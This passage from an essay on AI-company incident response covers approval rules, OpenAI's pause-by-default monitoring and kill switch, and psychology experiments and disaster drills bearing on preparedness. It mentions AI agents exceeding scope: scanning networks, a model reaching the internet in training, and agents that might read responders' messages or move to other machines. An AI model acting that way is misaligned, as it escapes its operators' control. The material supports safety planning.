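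Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful about redundancy. In the 1980s they began studying organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. On US aircraft carriers, several people watched each landing from different positions and compared what they saw over separate channels. Junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw a problem. During busy periods, whoever knew most about a problem made the decisions, whatever their rank.

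The carrier crews had overlapping checks without obvious shirking, which counts against any claim that redundancy must fail. But the researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so their work can't show that redundancy caused the success. In a 1994 reply to Sagan, La Porte objected that his group had never claimed to have a recipe for safety. The crews also practised the same task many times a day and quickly saw the results of their mistakes. An AI company's reviewers may go for years without facing a severe danger, and during that time nobody will know whether they have stopped checking carefully.

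### Who approves a launch

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different rules about who must agree before a risky model goes ahead. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its process, the company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision. OpenAI states that he can decide without the group and that the group can't "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

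An advisory group adds much less protection than a group with a veto. Suppose its members never miss a danger, but the chief executive overrules one in ten of their correct objections. Ten per cent of dangerous launches still go ahead, the same share as with a single reviewer who misses one danger in ten. The rule that the group cannot hold up a decision is easier to justify in an emergency, because it lets the chief executive stop a model without waiting for a committee to meet.

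Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, is vague about who takes part, stating that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Outsiders and OpenAI also disagree about who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

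Anthropic requires two people to approve its Risk Reports. Its experts draft a report every three to six months and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report.

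Anthropic may conclude that AI systems such as its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, yet argue for proceeding because its models add relatively little to the danger that rivals create anyway. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the two executives can't approve the report alone, and the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval. The extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting. But the policy lets the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives, make judgement calls about how to interpret it, presumably including whether the argument's role is "major" and the check therefore applies.

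Anthropic's arrangement is a hierarchy of two approvers, or four when the argument about rivals matters. All four would read the same Risk Report, so an omission by its drafters could mislead them all. The Trust can also choose a majority of the board, which makes those two bodies less independent of each other. The share of dangerous decisions that pass could therefore be higher than the one in 10,000 expected if each of the four independently missed 10 per cent of dangers. Anthropic also gives unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who have no veto but whose own work might help them notice an error.

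Google DeepMind's public rules are the hardest to interpret. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires approval from an appropriate corporate governance body before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. The February 2025 version named several bodies as examples, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, but did not specify whether one approval was enough. If three councils were each as accurate as the reviewers above, requiring all three to approve would let through 0.1 per cent of dangerous launches, while allowing any one to approve would let through 27.1 per cent.

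### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board learned in November 2023 that the legal right to make a decision doesn't guarantee that it will hold. On Friday the 17th, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard of the decision just before the public did.

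Murati soon wanted Altman back, and by Sunday night the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors left the board.

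The law firm WilmerHale reviewed these events for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, and had not expected the upheaval.

The directors had chosen a successor but had not secured her support for the dismissal. They also depended on people who all had a reason to resist. Many employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt. A board that relies on staff to carry out its orders can therefore suffer a common-cause failure, in which one event turns nearly all of them against it.

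If the Saturday engineer's alert had come that weekend, when the company had three chief executives in three days, an order to keep the run going might have come from someone who lost the post before morning. A company can protect its emergency response from a leadership dispute by giving authority to whoever is incident commander on the rota and stating that this authority continues if the chief executive changes. The board can also choose an emergency successor in advance and ask whether that person would serve if the board dismissed the chief executive.

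A month after the crisis, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which gave the board the right to reverse its leaders' decisions on risk. Reversing a launch is less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, so directors may be more willing to do it. But if the chief executive refused to comply, their last resort would again be to dismiss him.

### Pausing by default

A company can avoid some disputes over authority by deciding in advance what happens if nobody reaches a decision. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026. When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

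OpenAI's rule requires anyone who wants the run to continue to show that the alarm is false, whereas an engineer would otherwise need a good enough reason to interrupt colleagues' work. A responder who is 90 per cent sure that an alarm is false should still pause under this rule. That fits the calculation in the Saturday example well, because the remaining 10 per cent chance of a real intrusion is above the 2.5 per cent at which stopping became worthwhile.

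Press accounts made the rule sound firmer than OpenAI's own wording did. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the procedures call for staff to pause the run immediately if they can't rule out a real problem in time. OpenAI wrote that staff are "expected to pause", and according to its technical report on the breach, paged responders "have the option" to end an experiment. An expectation to pause leaves a tired engineer more room to give the launch team another hour first.

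OpenAI also doesn't specify whether one team's conclusion is enough to clear an alarm. Suppose three teams work independently, and each wrongly clears a real violation 10 per cent of the time. If any one of them can let the run continue, 27.1 per cent of real violations will be cleared. If all three must agree that the alarm is false, only 0.1 per cent will be. Three teams are unlikely to be independent if they are on the same conference call, listening to the first engineer's explanation.

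The new rule's effect also depends on what counts as a "false positive". On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning on its research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in a test of hacking skills, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The new rule might not have changed that advice. The alarm had correctly detected scanning, but staff could have called it false because they knew which test had caused it. A stricter rule would let them clear an alarm only after confirming that the agents had stayed within their permitted scope.

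OpenAI applied the rule to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It added the same monitoring to all tool use by its more capable Astra model. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, so an hour could pass before a pause. When a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, the system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

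As OpenAI first described it, the default depended on somebody answering the page, so the run would continue if all three teams were unreachable. In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was building a system to end evaluations automatically when staff did not respond within a short period. It also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected outsiders and approve a restart. It plans to add these rules to its existing incident response plan.

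OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, is the company's central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the software running the model checks each job's identification number before producing any output. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, it blocks output from every research job instead of letting them run unprotected.

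Cutting off the model's output may leave the surrounding program running. That could help investigators, who may want to examine the program's memory, but commands an agent has already started could also keep running. The response team would still have to find and stop them.

Automatic stops are easier to accept if staff can reverse them. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, after observing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Staff lose some time in such a pause but can usually keep their work.

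Frequent false alarms could still weaken the rule through the kind of drift Rasmussen described. OpenAI has not published how often staff have used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If OpenAI reported both numbers every few months, outsiders could see whether responders were still pausing work when unsure.

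## What controlled experiments show

How people react to deadlines, luck and practice affects whether responders keep pausing runs after a month of false alarms. Psychologists study these reactions in controlled experiments, changing one condition and comparing what people do. Incentives can explain why a sensible manager puts off preparation. Experiments can test whether people also put it off when preparing would earn them more, and whether the usual remedies help.

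### Choosing the task that expires first

Some people will choose a task with a smaller reward merely because it expires sooner. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on this. In one, students chose between two identical tasks. The reward was five Hershey's Kisses (small chocolates) for one task and three for the other, according to the marketing newsletter Why We Buy (*Mere Urgency Effect*). When the three-chocolate task had the shorter deadline, 31 per cent of the students chose it, compared with 13 per cent when it was no more urgent than the other. Both deadlines left plenty of time, so the shorter one was no reason to accept fewer chocolates.

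People can reasonably do urgent work first because it may bring rewards sooner and more reliably, because the important task may be harder, or because they plan to do the important task afterwards. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for these reasons, according to the abstract reprinted by National Affairs. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the effect was stronger among people who generally felt busy, so it may also be stronger in a company where everyone is rushing towards a launch. It weakened when the researchers drew people's attention to the rewards as they chose between tasks.

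About two-thirds of the students still chose five chocolates despite the deadline, so the effect may be too small to explain by itself why a response plan waits for a year. If an engineer made a fresh choice every week and picked the urgent task 31 per cent of the time, the chance of her putting the plan off ten weeks in a row would be less than one in 100,000. But the 31 per cent may be people who nearly always give way to a deadline, and a company that put one of them in charge of the plan might never get it. Each student chose only once, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

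### Learning about rare events from experience

People who read that a disaster has a 10 per cent chance treat it differently from people who learn the odds from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to sample the payoffs before choosing one for a single draw with real money. Each student faced three of six problems, and the payoffs were in points worth two cents each.

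| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the higher-value option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
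| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32 most resembles a decision about preparedness. The certain loss is like the yearly cost of a programme, and it is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2. Most students who read the odds accepted the certain loss, but only 28 per cent of those who sampled did. In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event mattered less to them than to those who read the odds, though the difference in the second problem was not statistically significant.

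This happens largely because people sample too little. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Someone who samples a 10 per cent event seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). For a 2 per cent event, the chance is 87 per cent. Even people who sample more are more likely to see too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent event, they should each expect to see it twice. On average, 392 of them will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more.

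The students' samples affected their choices. Of the 25 students given the problem with a possible loss of 32, 12 saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event, also influenced choices more than earlier draws. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

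Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that sampling error could account for the whole result, because the students weighed what they had seen in the ordinary way but hadn't seen enough. Barron and Ursino (2013) replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined the results of experiments that used this sampling method, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between reading the odds and sampling them, but some of the gap remained when sampling error was almost absent. The gap is the best-replicated finding on neglect.

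The distinction matters because companies can enlarge a sample by sharing records, but sharing would do less to correct any tendency to discount a known danger. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance per year of a serious near miss (an invented figure). Over three years, a company that knows only its own history has a 27 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If all five share their records, that chance rises to 79 per cent.

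Managers at AI companies partly resemble both groups of students, since they have read about the danger but go to work every day without seeing it. When people are told they can choose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they tend to choose the sure loss at first. After fewer than five rounds of making this choice and seeing the results, they come to prefer the gamble. A manager may therefore sincerely support a yearly drill when she reads the risk assessment, then lose interest after a few quarters without an incident.

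### Reading a lucky escape as success

Near misses often reassure people instead of reminding them of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they evaluate them as successes. They asked business students and people in the space industry, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the outcome varied. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw caused trouble after launch and only luck saved the mission, and in a third the same flaw destroyed it. People who read about the lucky escape rated the manager about as highly as those who read about the clean success.

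In another experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose each day how much wheel damage to risk. According to the paper's online companion, every participant received data on failures, and one group, which also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, took more risk. Because both groups had the failure data, the difference came from how safe the near misses made the situation feel.

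It can be reasonable to feel slightly safer after a near miss. Suppose an engineer thinks that an ignored alert has either a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of leading to serious harm, and considers the two equally likely. If she ignores one alert and nothing happens, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50 to about 45 per cent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45). This assumes she learned nothing else from the alert. If it also revealed that an agent had got past one of two barriers, she should probably be more worried than before.

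Later experiments found the same effect with other hazards. In a 2011 paper on floods and hurricanes, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. It found that people take more risk when the description leads them to see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they see it as one that almost happened.

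In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who heard about an earlier hurricane that had done no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing or who heard about a near miss with some visible harm. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks. AI companies could apply this finding by describing in incident reports what an AI agent could have reached, as well as what it did reach.

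Dillon and Tinsley worked on all these experiments, so the results are less independent than if separate teams had produced them. The results do fit a study of NASA's records. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA staff recognised more near misses when leaders put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and stressed the project's importance. The study used existing records and didn't randomly assign leadership styles, so other differences between the projects may explain some of the result.

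### Missing branches

Writing a response plan usually starts with a list of things that could go wrong. A fault tree is such a list drawn as a diagram, with a failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. It normally includes a branch for all other causes, which readers are supposed to use for anything the other branches leave out.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a fault tree. The full tree divided the reasons a car might fail to start into the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and all other problems. Participants estimated the percentage of failures due to each branch. Those who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent to all other problems. A second group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and vandalism branches. If they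 had noticed what was missing, they should have attributed 46.8 per cent to all other problems, but they attributed 14 per cent. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and other engine branches, should have attributed 61.1 per cent to all other problems but attributed 22.7 per cent.

Experienced mechanics did better, but when part of the tree was missing, their estimate for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. Adding detail to the tree had little effect, but splitting one branch into two made people think its causes were more important. A company that lists three kinds of misuse separately but puts every kind of rogue agent under one heading may therefore worry too much about misuse.

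Other researchers have confirmed the error and disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

1. Causes that aren't on the page don't come to mind (availability).
2. Readers can't tell where a missing cause belongs, so they may put it under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity).
3. Readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility).

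These explanations call for different precautions. If causes don't come to mind, staff should write their own lists before they see the official one. If the categories are ambiguous, the plan may already cover the danger, but under a heading that sends the alarm to the wrong team. If readers trust the list too much, telling them plainly that it is incomplete may help.

Cars are also an easy case, because everyone knows that batteries go flat. The mechanics forgot causes they had repaired many times. An AI developer's list of possible failures may omit one that no one has ever seen, and these experiments give no reason to expect the people who read that list to do better.

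### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem is a popular way to find missing causes. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, developed it for project teams. Before a plan goes ahead, the leader announces that it has failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, the team collects them, and the planners revise the plan. A team preparing for the Saturday-night alert might hear: "It's Monday. The agent was on the other company's servers for nine hours before we stopped it. Why?" Someone might write that nobody added the deputy commander's new phone number to the rota. People can mention this more easily when the leader has asked for reasons than when they have to object to a colleague's plan.

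In a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article on the method, Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30 per cent. Consultants and management writers have repeated the figure since.

The original experiments don't support the word "correctly". Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain invented events, varying whether each event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain to happen. They looked at how many reasons people gave and what kind. An invented event has no true cause, so nobody could count correct answers. The 30 per cent seems to describe an increase in the number of reasons. A team that would have listed 10 might list 13, but the experiments don't establish whether the extra three are good.

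In the 1989 results, being certain of the outcome led people to give more reasons, and more concrete ones. Looking back from the future made little difference in itself, which suggests that the popular explanation of the method is slightly wrong. A leader who asks "Imagine it's next year: what might have gone wrong?" still leaves the outcome uncertain, and so probably loses most of the benefit.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a university's plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. One group did a premortem, one listed the plan's weaknesses, one listed its strengths and weaknesses, one gave a general critique, and a comparison group used no method. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

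Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The drop could also be a side effect of explaining a failure. Ross and colleagues (1977) had people read psychiatric case histories and explain why a patient might later have done something such as committing suicide or joining the Peace Corps. The readers knew the event was hypothetical, but they thought it more likely after explaining it. A premortem could lower people's confidence in the same way, even when their plan is excellent.

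In a better test, researchers would plant ten flaws in a plan and count how many teams found with each method. A premortem takes an hour, makes criticism easier, and probably produces a longer list of possible causes of failure. Those are good enough reasons to use one on a response plan, but completing one doesn't show that the plan is safe.

### Working from a checklist in a crisis

The evidence is better for checklists that responders use during an emergency. In 2013, Arriaga and colleagues published a randomised trial of crisis checklists for operating theatres. Seventeen surgical teams from three hospitals went through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest.

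The teams missed 23 per cent of the key lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had a checklist. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97 per cent of participants said they would want one used if they were the patient. In an earlier pilot by members of the same group, with only two teams, the figures were 24 and 4 per cent.

These differences are large in practice. Suppose an emergency has ten key steps, and missing one doesn't change the chance of missing another. A team that misses 23 per cent of steps on average would complete all ten about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a team that misses 6 per cent. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the actual gap is probably narrower.

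These trained professionals knew most of the steps they missed, but forgot them because they were under pressure and doing several things at once. The on-call engineer on Saturday night is likely to do the same. She may know that killing the agent's process can erase the evidence and still kill it, unless she has a card in front of her with a written instruction to freeze the machine first.

However, the researchers chose emergencies for which they had written a checklist. They measured whether teams followed the right steps for a known type of crisis, which is easier than working out what type it is.

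### When the emergency doesn't look like the drill

In an experiment that Casner, Geven and Williams published in the same year, the difficulty for airline pilots was recognising the crisis. The researchers put 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a flight simulator and gave them three emergencies from their regular training: a stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during take-off. Each pilot faced these emergencies both in the familiar form used in training and in a less predictable form, as they might occur in service.

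When events unfolded as they did in training, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. When the same kinds of events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. Casner and his colleagues suggested that pilots had memorized the training routine. They knew what would happen in each session, so they got plenty of practice in carrying out the response but little in recognizing when they needed it.

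The experiment included only 18 pilots, too few to estimate precisely how much performance falls. But the pilots were professionals who had practised each emergency many times, and they still performed worse after a modest change in how it was presented. An AI company that rehearses the same theft of model weights every spring may be training its staff to handle only that exercise.

Varying the drills seems to help. In 2018, Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots in a simulator to handle faults in an aircraft's controls. The group that practised with unpredictable and varied scenarios later did better in a surprise test than the group that practised with predictable ones. An AI company could vary what sets off the alarm, who is on leave and which tools have stopped working, and sometimes not tell staff what the exercise is about.

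### From the simulator to an AI company

None of these experiments tested AI developers, and it isn't clear that anyone has run a comparable one with them. Some of the results carry over to AI developers better than others.

The experiments on neglect used small stakes. Hertwig's students could lose at most 64 cents on a draw, and people might think harder about a $10 billion loss. But other conditions at a company make neglect more likely. A "rare" outcome in that experiment had a 2.5 to 20 per cent chance per draw, and a student could draw again in a second. A manager gets the equivalent of one draw a year, with a much smaller chance of disaster. The near-miss results are more likely to apply to companies, since NASA staff and professional risk experts made the same mistake as students. All of these experiments tested individuals, though, and a company can assign someone to disagree.

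The results on response are hard to apply to AI companies for a different reason. Surgical teams and pilots are closer to a real emergency than students with chocolates are, but their professions have decades of accident records. Someone could write a checklist for a cardiac arrest because doctors have treated a great many. An AI company has few past incidents to base a checklist on, and following one for the wrong emergency could delay the response. An AI agent might also read the responders' messages or move its work to another machine, whereas a stalling aircraft doesn't react to what the pilot intends.

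The checklist results should apply best to steps that are the same in any incident, such as stopping the run and preserving the evidence. Companies can write checklists for these steps now. For diagnosis, the pilots' results are the more relevant warning, and staff can prepare for it only by practising on cases they don't expect.

Giving people a checklist doesn't ensure that they use it well. Hospitals in Ontario introduced one for routine surgery around 2010 and reported that staff used it in nearly every operation. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 of these hospitals before and after the change, and found that the share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Critics replied that staff may have ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. Researchers were watching Arriaga's teams, so those results may not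 apply to an engineer working alone at midnight.

An AI company could test its own procedures fairly cheaply by sending unannounced test alarms to the people on call, using a copy of a real run, and deciding at random which shifts have a checklist. Suppose 23 per cent of responders without the checklist and 6 per cent of those with it fail to stop the run within 30 minutes. The company would need about 63 test alarms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. At two alarms a week, this would take one company a little over a year, while three companies that pooled their results could finish in about five months.

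If tests are frequent, staff might learn to assume that an alarm is probably only a test. To limit that risk, the company could make test alarms indistinguishable from real ones, require the same pause for both, and wait until the run has stopped to tell the responder which it was.

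## What the record of exercises shows

A test alarm can show only whether one engineer will stop a run. A company has to put everyone involved through the same invented incident to learn whether the incident commander then takes charge, whether the lawyers let anyone warn the outside company, and whether the deputy knows that she is the deputy. Governments and large firms have run such exercises for decades. They nearly always find weaknesses, and the benefit depends largely on whether anyone then fixes them.

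### Choosing what to test

In a tabletop exercise, where people only talk through the incident, a commander might say she would page her deputy. In a live drill she sends the page, and it may go to a phone number the deputy gave up last year.

A two-hour tabletop exercise with eight people takes 16 hours of work, compared with 2,000 for the week-long drill in the earlier example. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute exercise about a fictional AI system. Tabletop exercises are well suited to testing who has authority, because a problem is obvious as soon as two people claim the same decision or nobody does. Testing anything that depends on equipment, passwords or speed requires a live drill.

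The designer of an exercise should start from a decision the company is unsure about. Hurley reports in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, asks clients why they want one. Another specialist told Hurley that many organisations hold an exercise only because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing a security-themed role-playing game with no measurable result. The designer should also set the pass criteria beforehand, because people who have just worked hard together for two hours will want to believe they did well.

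The next step is to list ways the decision could go wrong. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power, several of which can supply a scenario. With the fishbone method, a team works backwards from a bad outcome by repeatedly asking why it happened. If an agent spent six hours on another company's servers, the first answer might be that nobody stopped the run, and the second that the engineer thought she needed permission. An exercise could test each answer.

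Scenario analysis works forwards from a starting point to what could follow. Staff might start from a planned change, such as letting agents run for a week instead of an hour. A taxonomy, which sorts risks into categories, can help them notice gaps, such as having six scenarios about misuse and none about accidents. Staff can also draw a bow tie diagram, with the failure in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then mark the safeguards on each path, with prevention on the left and preparedness on the right. If a path on the right has no safeguard, a test would only confirm the gap, so the company should write the missing procedure first.

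Koessler and Schuett advise companies to combine several techniques, but expect that even using all of them will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They chose the techniques by judgement and did not test whether companies that use them find more dangers. Combining techniques still makes sense because the fault-tree experiments showed that people looking at one diagram rarely notice what it leaves out.

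### A two-hour example

Suppose an AI company holds an exercise to find out who can stop a run when the run's manager objects and the usual incident commander is away. The players are the on-call engineer, the run's manager, the deputy commander, a security specialist, a lawyer and a press officer. A note-taker who isn't playing records each decision, when it was made, who made it and what that person knew. Only the facilitator has seen the timetable.

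| Time | What the facilitator announces | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 14.00 | An alert suggests that an agent has logged in to a supplier's server with a password nobody gave it | The engineer pauses the run by 14.10 without asking permission |
| 14.15 | The run's manager says the server is only a test machine, and that a long pause will delay a launch by two days | The run stays paused until somebody confirms who owns the server |
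| 14.30 | The commander is on a flight, and the agent may be able to read the company's chat system | The deputy takes charge by 14.40 and moves the response to a separate channel |
| 14.50 | Logs show that two other runs with the same set-up have contacted the same server | The team pauses both by 15.00, preserves the state of all three machines, and sends the supplier a first message by 15.20 |

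The scenario ends at 15.20, which leaves 40 minutes for review. Each announcement after the first removes something the team was relying on. Hurley describes a consultant who does this by announcing that the chief information officer is stuck in a lift.

Suppose the engineer resumes the run at 14.20 because the manager is senior to her, and nobody writes to the supplier because the lawyer and the press officer each expect the other to draft the message. The company then needs two fixes, each with one owner and a deadline. By 1 March, the head of research changes the rule so that only the incident commander can resume a paused run. By 8 March, the chief lawyer approves a short standard warning that the commander can send without asking anyone.

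On 20 March the company tests both repairs again with different people and a different alarm, because pilots who knew their training routine did worse when the same emergency came unexpectedly. The retest could be a live drill on a copy of a real run. Each repair stays on the list until it passes.

### Google's annual disasters

Google shows that a software company can run disaster exercises routinely and on a large scale. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan of Google described the programme in a 2012 article in Communications of the ACM, *Weathering the Unexpected*. For several days each year, staff deliberately broke live systems, and the organisers kept leaders and key experts out of the response to see whether everyone else could manage without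 them.

The programme's organisers began by asking the main teams that served users to write tests that would cause no disruption, and they accepted some that weren't very useful in order to get people involved. Over several rounds they became stricter and more ambitious. They switched off the main servers that managed Google's source code, fixed the hidden dependencies this exposed, and then simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

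To simulate the earthquake, the organisers shut down a nearby data centre. Some teams moved their services to the computers on their desks to avoid the outage, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but the system for redirecting alarms to them was also down. An approvals system moved successfully to another site, but it couldn't be used because all the approvers were in Mountain View, as were the only people who could change the list of approvers.

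Google also had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first exercise, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people tried to join, and the organisers discovered that the line held only 40. They could not have learned this from the first exercise, which is a good reason to test repairs. In another test, a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel without its usual approvers. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure bill on his own credit card.

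Google's exercises occupied hundreds of staff for days, caused some accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue. The organisers required a plan for reversing each test and ran a command centre to monitor them all. A team that knew its service would fail could skip the test by recording a failure in advance, but no team could record a pass without being tested. An AI company could easily adopt the same rule. A team that wanted to skip a drill because of a launch would have to accept a recorded failure, which its managers would have to explain.

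Krishnan's account is good evidence that drills find weaknesses that aren't visible in documents, since Google's staff watched the procedures fail. It is weaker evidence that drills reduce harm, because she gives no figures for outages avoided or shortened. Google also had advantages that a new safety team may lack, including a vice-president who championed the exercises and product teams that lose money when a service goes down. A product team loses much less when an agent damages a stranger's server. Google DeepMind is part of the same corporate group, yet the Future of Life Institute's summary lists no answer from it about live drills.

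### The outage Facebook hadn't rehearsed

Facebook ran similar drills, called storms, but they did not cover the failure it had on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command that disconnected the backbone, the network linking its data centres. Communications of the ACM later recounted that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's address servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that other networks used to reach the servers. Facebook's services were unavailable for about six hours.

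The failure also disabled tools that engineers needed for the repair. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) confirms that the same cause affected the internal systems that staff used every day. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

Restarting was also dangerous, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical supply and caused new crashes. In past storm drills, staff had taken a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and brought it back, and Facebook (2021) credited that experience for a fairly quick restart without another widespread failure. But the company had never simulated losing the backbone.

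Facebook's drills had covered the loss of one part while the others kept working, but the outage was a common-cause failure, which disabled the services and the means of repairing them together. An AI company could face the same problem if it had to cut off its internal network to contain an agent and its responders used that network to log in, talk and read the response plan. The company might discover this before running a drill by asking what its responders need and what would take all of it away. Still, the part of the response that Facebook had practised apparently went well in an emergency nobody had imagined, which supports rehearsing steps that many incidents share.

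### Repairs that came too late

Officials have sometimes rehearsed a disaster very similar to one that later happened, but failed to fix in time the problems the exercise revealed. The best-known cases are Hurricane Pam, Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion.

| Exercise | Disaster that followed | Months between them | A weakness still open |
|---|---|---|---|
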